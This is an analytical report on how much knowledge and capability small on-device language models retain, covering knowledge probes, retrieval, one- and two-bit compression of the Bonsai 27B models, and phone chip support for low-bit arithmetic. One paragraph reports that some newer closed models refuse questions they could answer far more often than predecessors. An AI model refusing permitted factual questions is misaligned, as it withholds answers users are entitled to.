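Only the first row measures size directly, and it has the narrowest set of tests behind it.

### Obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested whether factual knowledge follows the densing law. The test used 1,400 questions, split evenly across seven tiers of obscurity. One easy question is what the capital of Portugal is. Harder ones include when a little-known university opened and what a rarely cited computer scientist works on.

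Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's accuracy is its average score across the tiers.

Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size alone explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. On the fitted line, a trillion-parameter model correctly answers about 72% of the questions and an 8-billion-parameter model about 39%.

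To look for progress over time, Li added release dates for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026:

**accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months**

The size coefficient β₁ is 0.149. If density doubles every 3.5 months, each doubling should raise accuracy as much as doubling the parameter count would, so accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5 per month. With Li's unrounded inputs, that is 1.29 percentage points per month. The measured gain was 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may be zero.

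The densing law implies a gain of 31 points over two years, nearly enough to close the 33-point gap between models with 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The measured rate implies a gain of 3 points, or 8 at the top of its confidence interval.

Li made the same calculation for standard benchmarks, using scores published by the developers.

| Test | Open-weight models | Gain per month at fixed size |
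| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

The SimpleQA sample is small, but its result agrees with the results from Li's own questions. The arrival of reasoning models probably explains part of the large gain on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning helps much less with recall. Li found that switching it on raised factual accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models.

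### Bits per parameter

Li explains this by arguing that skills, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed. A better method of solving equations may need fewer parameters and still work on every equation. But a model can't derive the year a particular bridge opened from general principles, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512.

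Experiments suggest that a model can store only a few bits of fact per parameter. Li cites an estimate of 2 bits by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li and one of 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. At 2 bits, 8 billion parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 GB, and a trillion can hold 250 GB. The smaller model could store at most 1.8 billion founding years, even if it did nothing else and got the names of the institutions for free. (A weight stored in 1.125 bits can't hold 2 bits of anything, so extreme compression may cost knowledge in particular.)

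The bound makes Li's result plausible but does not fully explain it, because a model can store far less than its capacity, leaving room for more facts. Li's framework divides parameters among facts, skills and language, so more efficient skills should also free some space for facts. Developers may see little value in teaching small models obscure facts. If so, part of the flat trend reflects their priorities, and a developer with different priorities could get somewhat more knowledge into a small model.

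Mixture-of-experts models also fit the storage explanation. Among 41 of them, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained only 41%. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, like Qualcomm's example, could therefore store roughly as much knowledge as a conventional model of that size.

### How well the result holds up

Li's first version had serious faults. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, mostly because a name could refer to several people or places. They also found that Li's code set negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced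 the original paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The trend stayed flat when Benjamin and Lawrence added controls for developer and model family, removed the models that defined the tiers, and scored the answers both ways. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero, which is less than 10 points over two years. Li's revised version, the source of the figures above, drops 89 ambiguous questions and no longer penalises wrong answers.

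Benjamin and Lawrence also dispute Li's claim to have falsified the densing law. They say the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, and that small models have improved on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. If so, both results can be correct, but it is a mistake to apply the 3.3-month doubling time to everything a model does.

Other studies support the link between size and knowledge, though they don't test for progress over time. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 answers. Among 16 conventional models, size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in answer quality. In their fits, a tenfold increase in the size of a Llama model improved quality about as much as a roughly 600-fold increase in the literature on a topic did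 at a fixed model size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used memorised passages to judge which of two models was larger, and at least 83% of its positive verdicts were correct.

On *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks for lists of facts, two models from the French company Mistral differed much more in knowledge than in skill. The larger, with 675 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on factual accuracy, and the smaller, with 24 billion, scored 15.8. On following the required format, the larger scored 58.9 and the smaller 59.6.

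Li's questions overstate how much the difference would matter to most phone users. Qwen 2.5 7B marks the top of the second tier, so five of the seven tiers contain only questions that a model roughly small enough to run on a phone got wrong when Li built the test. People ask about well-known things far more often than about minor bridges. The test also leaves out knowledge that mixes facts with general principles, such as how to diagnose a common illness, where a small model can work out part of the answer by reasoning.

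Refusals could also hide some progress. A model that knows a fact but declines to answer scores zero, and Li found that some newer closed models refuse much more often than their predecessors. If the same is true of open-weight models, knowledge at a fixed size may have grown slightly faster than the scores.

### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to store a fact in its weights if it can look the fact up. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. The collection can be in a phone's storage, which is much larger than its working memory.

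A small model's task is easiest when another system finds the exact fact and the model only has to pass it on. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) tested this with SimpleQA questions and facts supplied by Claude Opus 4.7. On a check of whether the answer agreed with the supplied fact, a model with 135 million parameters scored 90.4%, and one with 1.7 billion scored 97.2%. But Opus is a frontier model that runs in a data centre, so relying on it removes most of the reasons for running a model locally.

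Finding and combining facts is harder. *LMMR* (2026) gave eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters the same retrieval system and 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which often require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Qwen3.5 models gave exactly the right answer 36% of the time at 0.8 billion parameters, 46% at 2 billion and 57% at 4 billion. Of two models with about 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 scored 21% and Granite 4.0 Micro scored 54%.

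That last difference is encouraging for on-device AI, because the better-trained model did far better with roughly the same size and retrieval. Retrieval lets a model answer partly by reading and reasoning instead of from memory alone, and those abilities have been improving at a fixed model size.

It is less clear how large a local collection needs to be. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied the amount of text available for retrieval. One token of stored text per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they saw. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that is 3 billion tokens, or about 12 GB of plain text at four bytes per token, which many phones could store.

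Singh and colleagues filled their collections with random samples of web text, of at most 20 billion tokens, so a particular obscure fact might be missing from all of them. Their results therefore do not show that 12 GB can replace a large model's knowledge. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such studies, cites work by Shao and colleagues that found gains on knowledge-heavy tasks with collections of up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 TB of text. The review also warns against treating a stored token as equivalent to a training token, because the benefit depends on the search index, the documents and how well the model uses them.

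Singh and colleagues found that model size still matters when models can retrieve text. With retrieval, smaller models gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, but larger models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Retrieving only text the model had already seen in training gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. Much of the benefit therefore came from supplying information that was in the models' training data but that they could not reliably recall.

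Apple researchers tried storing the extra knowledge as parameters instead of text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a model with 160 million parameters fetches the 18 million that best suit the input from a bank of 4.6 billion. It performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. At 16 bits per weight, the bank takes 9.2 GB, but the model needs only 36 MB of it at a time. The bank is 29 times the size of the main model, so the method moves knowledge to a cheaper kind of memory without shrinking it. That could be very useful on a phone if the method works as well for models with billions of parameters.

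A model also has to recognise when to look something up. Li found that when Google's smaller Gemma models failed a hard question, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer 89% to 97% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano, the figure was 3% to 4%, so developers can train small models to be more cautious. An app could instead search before every answer, but the retrieved text would lengthen the prompt and the wait for a reply.

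The search itself also needs memory. Singh and colleagues matched questions with passages using an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than twice the size of the largest model that answered the questions. A phone would need a much smaller search model, and their results do not show how much of the benefit would remain with one.

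## Experiments with models stored at one or two bits per weight

If an app can use 6 GB of a phone's memory, a model with 27 billion parameters fits only if its weights average less than 1.8 bits each. Binary weights, which are −1 or +1, and ternary weights, which are −1, 0 or +1, are both small enough. In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B in both formats. The results, nearly all from PrismML itself, suggest that a model compressed this far stays good at maths and coding but gets noticeably worse at using tools. They do not show whether Bonsai beats a smaller, less compressed model that takes up the same memory.

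### How a group of weights shares one scale factor

The original weights vary in size as well as sign, so both formats also store a scale factor for each group of weights. Bonsai's groups have 128 weights, but eight are enough for an example.

The binary scale factor that gives the smallest squared error is the average absolute value of the weights, here 2.20 ÷ 8 = 0.275. In the ternary version, the three weights closest to zero become 0, and the scale factor is the average absolute value of the other five, 1.95 ÷ 5 = 0.39.

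| Original | 0.42 | −0.31 | 0.05 | −0.58 | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 0.275 | −0.275 | 0.275 | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.275 | −0.275 |
| Ternary | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |

The squared errors add up to 0.24 for binary and 0.08 for ternary. Binary weights can't represent anything near zero, so 0.05 becomes 0.275.

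A model uses its weights by multiplying each one by an input and adding up the results. With only three possible values, almost all the multiplication disappears:

**output = scale × (sum of inputs with weight +1 − sum of inputs with weight −1)**

The saving in arithmetic matters only on chips that can exploit it, but the saving in memory helps on any device.

A choice between three values carries log₂(3) ≈ 1.585 bits of information. Adding 0.125 bits for the scale factor gives 1.71 bits per weight, or 5.9 GB for the ternary Bonsai. The file people ran in July was larger. According to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the software stored each ternary value in a 2-bit slot, which brought the file to 7.2 GB and made it too large for an iPhone.

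Ternary weights can be packed more tightly by storing five in a byte, because five ternary values have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte has 256. A group of 128 then takes 26 bytes plus 2 for the scale factor, or 1.75 bits per weight. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) describes a method that takes advantage of zeros being common. It uses one bit to mark whether each weight is zero and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. If a fraction z of the weights are zero, the average is 2 − z bits per weight before scale factors. This was smaller than five-to-a-byte packing for 26 of the 29 ternary models tested, and it took 1.485 bits on the model with the most zeros. Even at that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 5.5 GB with its scale factors. That leaves very little of a phone's 6 GB for the KV cache, so for now only the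 binary version is a realistic phone model at this size.

Labels such as "1.58-bit" can also apply to only part of a model. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a ternary model that takes about 6.47 bits per parameter on disk, because the table for its 248,320 vocabulary entries stays at 16 bits. PrismML compresses that table too, so Bonsai's language model is as small as its label implies.

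### Rounding, retraining or training from scratch

The way to make a ternary model that takes the least compute is to round the weights of a finished one. *RoleQ* (2026) describes a method that does this in a few GPU-hours and produces a model with 1.59 bits per weight. The placement of the scale factors matters a great deal. With one scale factor per row of each weight matrix, ternary models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions. RoleQ places the scale factors according to what each part of the network does, which reduces perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to half. Its converted models still lose knowledge, but at 8 billion parameters, using a fraction of a bit more per weight on the most sensitive parts recovered about half of the MMLU score lost in conversion.

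Quantisation-aware training takes more computation than rounding the weights after training. During training, the model computes its answers with rounded weights, while the training software keeps a full-precision copy and adjusts that. Rounding is a step function, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, calculates each adjustment as if rounding left the weight unchanged. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that work well after rounding. Apple used this kind of training to compress its on-device model to about two bits per weight.

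There is little need to retrain a model stored at around 4 bits per weight. In PrismML's tests, a conventional 4-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.99, against 85.07 for the original. ParetoQ, a 2025 study by researchers at Meta, found that retrained models stayed close to the originals at 3 bits and above, but that their internal representations changed drastically at 2 bits and below. At 2 bits and below, retraining has to rebuild part of the model instead of just correcting rounding errors.

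The most expensive method is to train at low precision from the start. Microsoft researchers introduced BitNet, with binary weights, in 2023. They followed it in 2024 with a ternary version, BitNet b1.58, and reported that it matched a full-precision model of the same design at 3 billion parameters. In 2025 they released a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) gives the size of a ternary model's weights at that parameter count as about 500 MB when each weight is stored in 2 bits.

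Other groups have since trained much smaller models. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a ternary model with 132 million parameters and found that 60–62% of the weights in its middle layers were zero, compared with 45–55% in its outer layers. This suggests that the middle layers can tolerate fewer bits. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested models with only about 60,000 parameters and found that the performance lost by using ternary weights shrank with more training in transformers, the design behind most language models, but not in recurrent networks, although the comparison between the two was not clean.

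The same paper describes ParetoQ and Spectra as the most careful studies of how low-bit models scale. Spectra (2024) trained ternary and ordinary models of up to 3.9 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest ternary model took up fewer bits than an ordinary model with 830 million parameters, yet it matched the ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model on tests of common sense and knowledge, though it was worse at predicting web text. The test scores are encouraging for low-precision training, but 300 billion tokens is a small fraction of what developers now use. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage the more data the model has been trained on. If so, small models trained on more data will be harder to compress, and a forecast can't simply multiply the gains from better training by the gains from fewer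 bits.

Conversion is probably popular because it starts from a model that someone else has already trained. PrismML didn't have to pay for training Qwen3.6-27B, and it could switch to the stronger Qwen3.8-27B when that appeared. A company that trains ternary models from scratch has to pay for a full training run for each new model.

### What Bonsai 27B keeps and loses

PrismML tested the original and compressed models on 15 benchmarks with the same software and sampling settings, and let the models reason before answering. The table uses PrismML's published scores, and the last column divides the binary model's score by the original's.

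| Category | Original (54 GB) | Ternary (5.9 GB) | Binary (3.9 GB) | Binary ÷ original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 96% |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 92% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 84% |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 83% |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 82% |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 89% |

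PrismML summarises the bottom row by saying that the binary model "retains 90%" of the original, which makes the loss look misleadingly small. Seven of the 15 benchmarks test maths or coding, where the model lost least, and without them the figure falls to 84%. A percentage of the original score also obscures how much errors rose. The original got 15% of the available marks wrong on average and the binary version 24%, a 60% increase.

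Most of the loss in tool use comes from τ²-Bench, where the model has to help a simulated customer over a whole conversation. *Bonsai 27B gguf*, by w3ss, reposts PrismML's full results for the binary version. The τ²-Bench score fell from 82.9 to 61.3, so failures more than doubled. The score on BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly, fell from 77.1 to 70.7.

A small rise in the error rate can cause a drop of that size because a long task gives errors more chances to occur. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82% of its tasks. At 97.5% per step, it will complete only 60%. A test of single-step questions would show a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

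Different ways of compressing the same model lose different abilities, so which version looks best can depend on the test. PrismML's tests included a conventional "2-bit" build, which actually uses 2.8 bits per weight and takes up 9.4 GB. It scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux exam questions, ahead of the ternary (88.1) and binary (82.8) versions of Bonsai. But it scored only 57.5 on the AIME 2026 maths competition, while both Bonsai versions scored about 87.

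### The "lossless" successor

PrismML released Bonsai 2, a ternary version of Qwen3.8-27B, in September 2026. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported an average of 83.9, or 98.2% of the original's 85.4, and described the model as practically "lossless". It also said that the model kept much of its ability on long tasks.

Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* reported Bonsai 2's scores on several long agent tasks that the earlier average had left out.

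| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld (tasks across simulated apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (self-contained programming problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

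Bonsai 2 nearly matched the original model on self-contained programming problems but was far behind on multi-step tasks. It completed none of the DeepSWE tasks, a result that would have been hard to predict from its 98% retention figure.

Bonsai 2.5's recovery is good news for compression. The model has the same base and 5.9 GB footprint as Bonsai 2, so a shortage of bits can't explain most of what Bonsai 2 lost. PrismML says it worked on interpreting the results of tool calls, recovering from failed steps and avoiding repetitive loops. The original Qwen3.8-27B did not get this extra training, which makes the two models harder to compare. On τ³-Bench, another test of tool use, Bonsai 2.5 scored slightly higher than the original, 73.9 to 72.8. Some of its recovery may therefore come from practice at agent tasks instead of better compression.

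### Tests by people outside PrismML

The German site KIberblick looked for independent measurements after both autumn releases and found none (*Bonsai 2 27B*, 2026; *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop*, 2026). The 98.2% figure and the benchmark scores above, for all the Bonsai models and the builds PrismML compared them with, are therefore PrismML's own.

A few individuals have run smaller tests. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, compared Bonsai 2 with a 4-bit build of the same original model on a gaming graphics card. Bonsai 2 generated text 1.8 times as fast but got only 12 of 47 routing tasks right, against 19 for the 4-bit build. The lost items all failed on the same field of the answer. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 47 items, but failures concentrated in one field look more like damage to a specific ability than chance.

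KIberblick also collected reports from the discussion site Hacker News. On one user's private set of eight long agent tasks, Bonsai 2.5 solved five, the same number as Bonsai 2, but in 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. These results did not show the large improvement in PrismML's table, but eight tasks are too few to contradict it. Another user, running the model on a MacBook, asked for a simple loan calculator, and the model hit its output limit without producing anything usable.

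These reports support PrismML's claims about memory and speed. They are more negative about quality than its headline figures, but they are too small and informal to replace its quality benchmarks.

### The best model that fits in the same bytes

For most phone users, the useful comparison is between a compressed model and the best model of any kind that takes up the same memory, since the compressed model's original would not fit on their phones. A good "4-bit" build uses 5.2 effective bits per weight, so the memory Bonsai occupies could hold a smaller model of the following size.

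| Bonsai version | Memory for weights | Parameters that fit at 5.2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary 27B | 3.9 GB | 6 billion |
| Ternary 27B, ideal packing | 5.9 GB | 9 billion |
| Ternary 27B, 2-bit slots | 7.2 GB | 11 billion |

PrismML's table for the July models includes no such rivals and compares Bonsai only with versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The announcement says that Bonsai takes less space than a 2-billion-parameter model at full precision, but a 6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would be a more sensible use of the same 4 GB.

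PrismML also promotes a measure it calls intelligence density:

**density = −log₂(1 − score ÷ 100) ÷ size in GB**

The binary Bonsai has a density of 0.53, and the original model has 0.05. Dividing by size favors small models so heavily that density can't be used to determine which model is more useful. A 1 GB model that scored 50 would have a density of 1.0, almost twice Bonsai's, but would be much worse at nearly everything.

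One user made a rough equal-size comparison, which is the right kind, in *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The user ran both July versions of Bonsai and a 4-bit Gemma 4 12B on a 16 GB gaming card and found Gemma much faster and clearly better. The binary Bonsai was also "extremely verbose in thinking". The user gave no quality scores, so this is only an impression.

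The research is more favourable to low-bit models. Spectra's ternary model did far better than its size in bits would suggest. ParetoQ found that, for a given model size in bytes, 2-bit, 3-bit and ternary models were about equally accurate and generally beat 4-bit and binary ones. Ternary is therefore more promising than binary. The 3.9 GB that holds 27 billion binary weights could hold about 18 billion ternary ones, and a ternary model of that size might well work better on a phone.

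A more direct test is now possible with the ternary models PrismML (2026) added in October, which have 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and are made from the Qwen3.5 family. At 1.76 bits per weight, the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 2 GB, the same as a 3-billion-parameter model at 5.2 bits. A fair test would use models from the same generation, since a newer base model could score higher even if compression gave no advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* similarly requires phone models of all kinds to fit in 8 GB after quantisation, including the cache for 8,000 tokens.

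Models of equal size in bytes have about the same ceiling on decoding speed, but they differ in prefill speed. A 27-billion-parameter model does 4.5 times as much arithmetic on a prompt as a 6-billion-parameter one, so the user may wait 4.5 times as long for the first word. If the model with more parameters also writes longer reasoning, as the forum user found, it will take longer to finish. Tests that compare models of equal size in bytes should therefore report total time alongside the score.

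The comparison also gives an upper limit on how far compression can bring a forecast forward. Going from 6 to 27 billion parameters takes 2.2 doublings. If capability density doubles every 3.3 to 3.5 months, ordinary progress would deliver the same gain in a little over seven months. Binary compression saves that much time only if it doesn't lower quality, and Bonsai's scores show that it does. The gain also can't be repeated, because a developer who has gone from 5.2 bits per weight to 1.125 has almost no bits left to remove.

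### How many facts fit in a one-bit weight

Factual knowledge is the ability most likely to decline at one or two bits per weight, because storing facts takes bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated that a model can hold 2 bits of fact per parameter, by training models on controlled sets of artificial facts and calculating how much information they had stored. Reducing the weights to 8 bits did not lower that amount. At 4 bits it fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports.

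Dividing by the bits each weight occupies shows how efficiently each format uses memory.

| Bits per weight | Bits of fact per parameter | Bits of fact per stored bit | Facts in 4 GB of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 0.125 | 4 billion bits |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 billion bits |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 5.6 billion bits |

On these figures, a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits holds more facts than an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though both take 4 GB. If that carried over to ordinary models, compressing below 8 bits would reduce the knowledge a phone could store per gigabyte. It may not carry over fully, because the experiment filled models to capacity and quantised them after training. Ordinary models probably have spare room, and training with rounded weights could use the bits better.

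*How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the source of the higher estimate of 3.6 bits, found that moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. That explains why developers can remove so many bits with little loss of performance, but this has to stop being possible somewhere above one bit per weight.

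If Qwen3.6-27B were filled to a capacity of 2 bits of information per parameter, the binary Bonsai, with 1.125 bits per weight, could keep at most 56% of its facts and the ternary version at most 86%. At a capacity of 3.6 bits, the limits would be 31% and 48%. These limits assume perfect use of every bit, but the best result in the table above used a quarter of its bits.

Heavy quantisation probably removes rare facts first. *Physics of Language Models* found that models stored 1 bit of knowledge per parameter when they saw each fact 100 times in training, half of what they stored after 1,000 exposures. *Saying, Not Knowing* found that heavily quantised small models still wrote rare words they could no longer define. Users could easily miss this loss because the text still reads well.

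Bonsai's scores are consistent with this. On MMLU-Redux, the error rate rose from 6.6% to 12.0% in the ternary version and 17.3% in the binary one. But MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of textbook material, and none of PrismML's 15 benchmarks tests recall of obscure facts.

Li's questions could do that. On Li's fitted line, accuracy changes by 15.9 points for each tenfold change in size. If the binary model kept 56% of the original's facts, it should score like a model with 15 billion parameters, about 4 points below the original. At 31%, the drop would be 8 points. A 6-billion-parameter model stored at 5.2 bits per weight takes up as much space as the binary Bonsai and should score about 10 points below the original, assuming it lost no facts when compressed. The binary model would match that score if it kept 22% of the original's facts (6 ÷ 27). Keeping that many would mean filling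 40% of its bits with facts if the original holds 2 bits per parameter, or 71% if the original holds 3.6. Both figures are well above the quarter reached in the best of the storage results. Until somebody runs the test, it is safer to assume that the number of facts a phone can store grows with the gigabytes available for weights, however many parameters developers fit into them.

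## Chip support for very low-bit arithmetic

A phone can store a model's weights in one or two bits each even if its processor can't multiply numbers in that format. With emulated support, the processor loads the compact weights from main memory, expands them to 8 or 16 bits in a small memory on the chip, and then multiplies them. A chip with native support multiplies the low-bit weights directly.

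Emulation already brings the main benefits of compression. The weights stay compact in main memory, and the chip reads them in that form for every token, so the model takes up less space and can generate text faster. Native support removes the work of expanding the weights and allows simpler circuits, which can also shorten prefill and save energy.

Expanding weights adds little time if the software overlaps it with other work. *T-MAN* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software for Qualcomm's phone NPUs in which one part of the chip fetches a block of weights while another expands the previous block and a third multiplies the one before that. The whole process took only 10% longer than the multiplication alone.

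Expanding weights with the NPU's standard floating-point operations took ten times as long as with Wei and colleagues' method. The program llm.npu avoids some of this work by keeping two copies of the model, an 8-bit one for prefill and a 4-bit one for decoding, but it ran out of memory on a 12 GB phone with 8-billion-parameter models.

### Adding, subtracting and looking up

With ternary weights, a chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying it. For inputs 5, 3, 8 and 2 and weights +1, −1, 0 and +1, the result before scaling is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4. A native ternary circuit therefore needs little more than an adder. Ordinary processors lack such circuits, so they expand the weights and use their multipliers. This wastes the saving in arithmetic, as Geens, Heldens and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators*.

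Software can recover some of the saving with a lookup table. Two ternary weights have only nine possible combinations, so a program can work out every possible result for a pair of inputs in advance. For inputs 5 and 3, it needs to store four results:

| Weights | Result |
| --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 8 |
| +1, 0 | 5 |
| +1, −1 | 2 |
| 0, +1 | 3 |

Two zero weights give 0, and the other four combinations are the negatives of those in the table. Each layer of a model applies thousands of rows of weights to the same inputs, so the program builds the table once and looks up a result for each row. Larger groups of weights need fewer lookups but bigger tables, with 13 entries for three weights and 121 for five. Geens and colleagues found that groups of three took the least chip area in one design they tested.

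Lookup tables have made existing chips much faster at running low-bit models, so developers can get much of the benefit of low-bit arithmetic without waiting for new chips. *T-MAC* (2024) describes a method for ordinary CPUs that ran a 2-bit, 7-billion-parameter Llama model 2.8 times as fast as llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. It also cut energy use by 60–70%. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, it ran a ternary model with 3 billion parameters at 11 tokens per second. *Vec-LUT* (2025) applies the idea to prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, and reports speeds up to 4.2 times those of comparable CPU software.

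### The formats chips compute in

Format names on a chip's specification sheet can be misleading. In Qualcomm's *AI hardware cores/accelerators*, a 2024 guide for developers, "INT4" means 4-bit weights multiplied by 8-bit activations (the intermediate values a model computes), and "INT16" means 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations. A chip can also accept a format without computing in it. Some Qualcomm NPUs accept 32-bit models but do the arithmetic in 16 bits, according to the company's *Acceleration Support*.

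Qualcomm appears to have added support for 2-bit integers (INT2) in 2025. Its *Snapdragon 8 Elite SM8750 3 AB Product Brief* lists no format below INT4, but its *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*, for the next generation, lists INT2. TWIML AI's *Snapdragon Summit 2025 performance gains meet ecosystem momentum* covers the Gen 5 announcement. Wei and colleagues, who tested the two generations before the Gen 5, also report that the NPU had no native 2-bit support. INT2 has four possible values, enough for ternary weights, which need three.

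MediaTek says its Dimensity 9500 phone chip supports BitNet's 1.58-bit ternary format. Such support means the chip can run a ternary model, but not necessarily that it multiplies ternary weights directly. Georganas and colleagues expand ternary weights to 8-bit integers on Intel's recent laptop and desktop CPUs, and to 16-bit floating point on its Xe2 graphics processors.

Apple's developer tools can store weights in as little as one bit each, but its Neural Engine has computed in 16-bit floating point and, since the A17 Pro (2023), in 8-bit integers. AMD's XDNA 2 laptop NPU uses 8-bit integers and a 16-bit format whose values share exponents. Nvidia's RTX 50 gaming cards can compute in formats as small as 4-bit floating point.

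| Processor | Smallest arithmetic format | Handling of ternary weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite NPU | INT4 | Expands them |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 NPU | INT2 | Could use them as INT2 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9500 NPU | Unclear | Runs BitNet models |
| Intel Arrow Lake and Lunar Lake CPUs | 8-bit integer | Expand them |
| Apple Neural Engine | 8-bit integer | Expands them |
| AMD XDNA 2 NPU | 8-bit integer | Expands them |
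| Nvidia RTX 50 series | 4-bit floating point | Expands them |

A native format is also of little use if its scale factors are too coarse. Qualcomm's software for 4-bit weights uses one scale factor for a whole channel (a row or column of the weight matrix). Wei and colleagues used one for every 64 weights, and their emulated 2-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B predicted text better than the native 4-bit one, with a perplexity of 12.8 against 18.6. Bonsai uses one scale factor for every 128 weights, so INT2 hardware may be unsuitable for it unless the hardware can apply scale factors that often.

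### Qualcomm's 2026 NPU

Qualcomm's latest NPU seems to benefit models at 4 bits and above more than one-bit or ternary models. It arrived in September 2026 with two phone chips, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, as Killian (2026) reports in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming*. The NPU's main changes are a new Element Accelerator and 50% more shared memory, according to Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026).

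La Rocco writes in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6* that the Element Accelerator handles operations that treat each number separately, such as additions, comparisons and activation functions. Expanding compact weights is another such operation, and Wei and colleagues found that earlier Qualcomm NPUs did it slowly. The new unit might therefore speed up emulation, but Qualcomm doesn't claim that it does.

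The larger shared memory reduces accesses to main memory, but it is far too small to hold a model. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Talks Next-Gen Oryon CPU, Adreno GPU, and Hexagon NPU* says Qualcomm did not disclose its capacity. The older NPU that Wei and colleagues describe had 8 MB. Even four times that capacity would hold less than 1% of the 3.9 GB binary Bonsai, so the chip would still have to read almost all the weights from main memory for every token.

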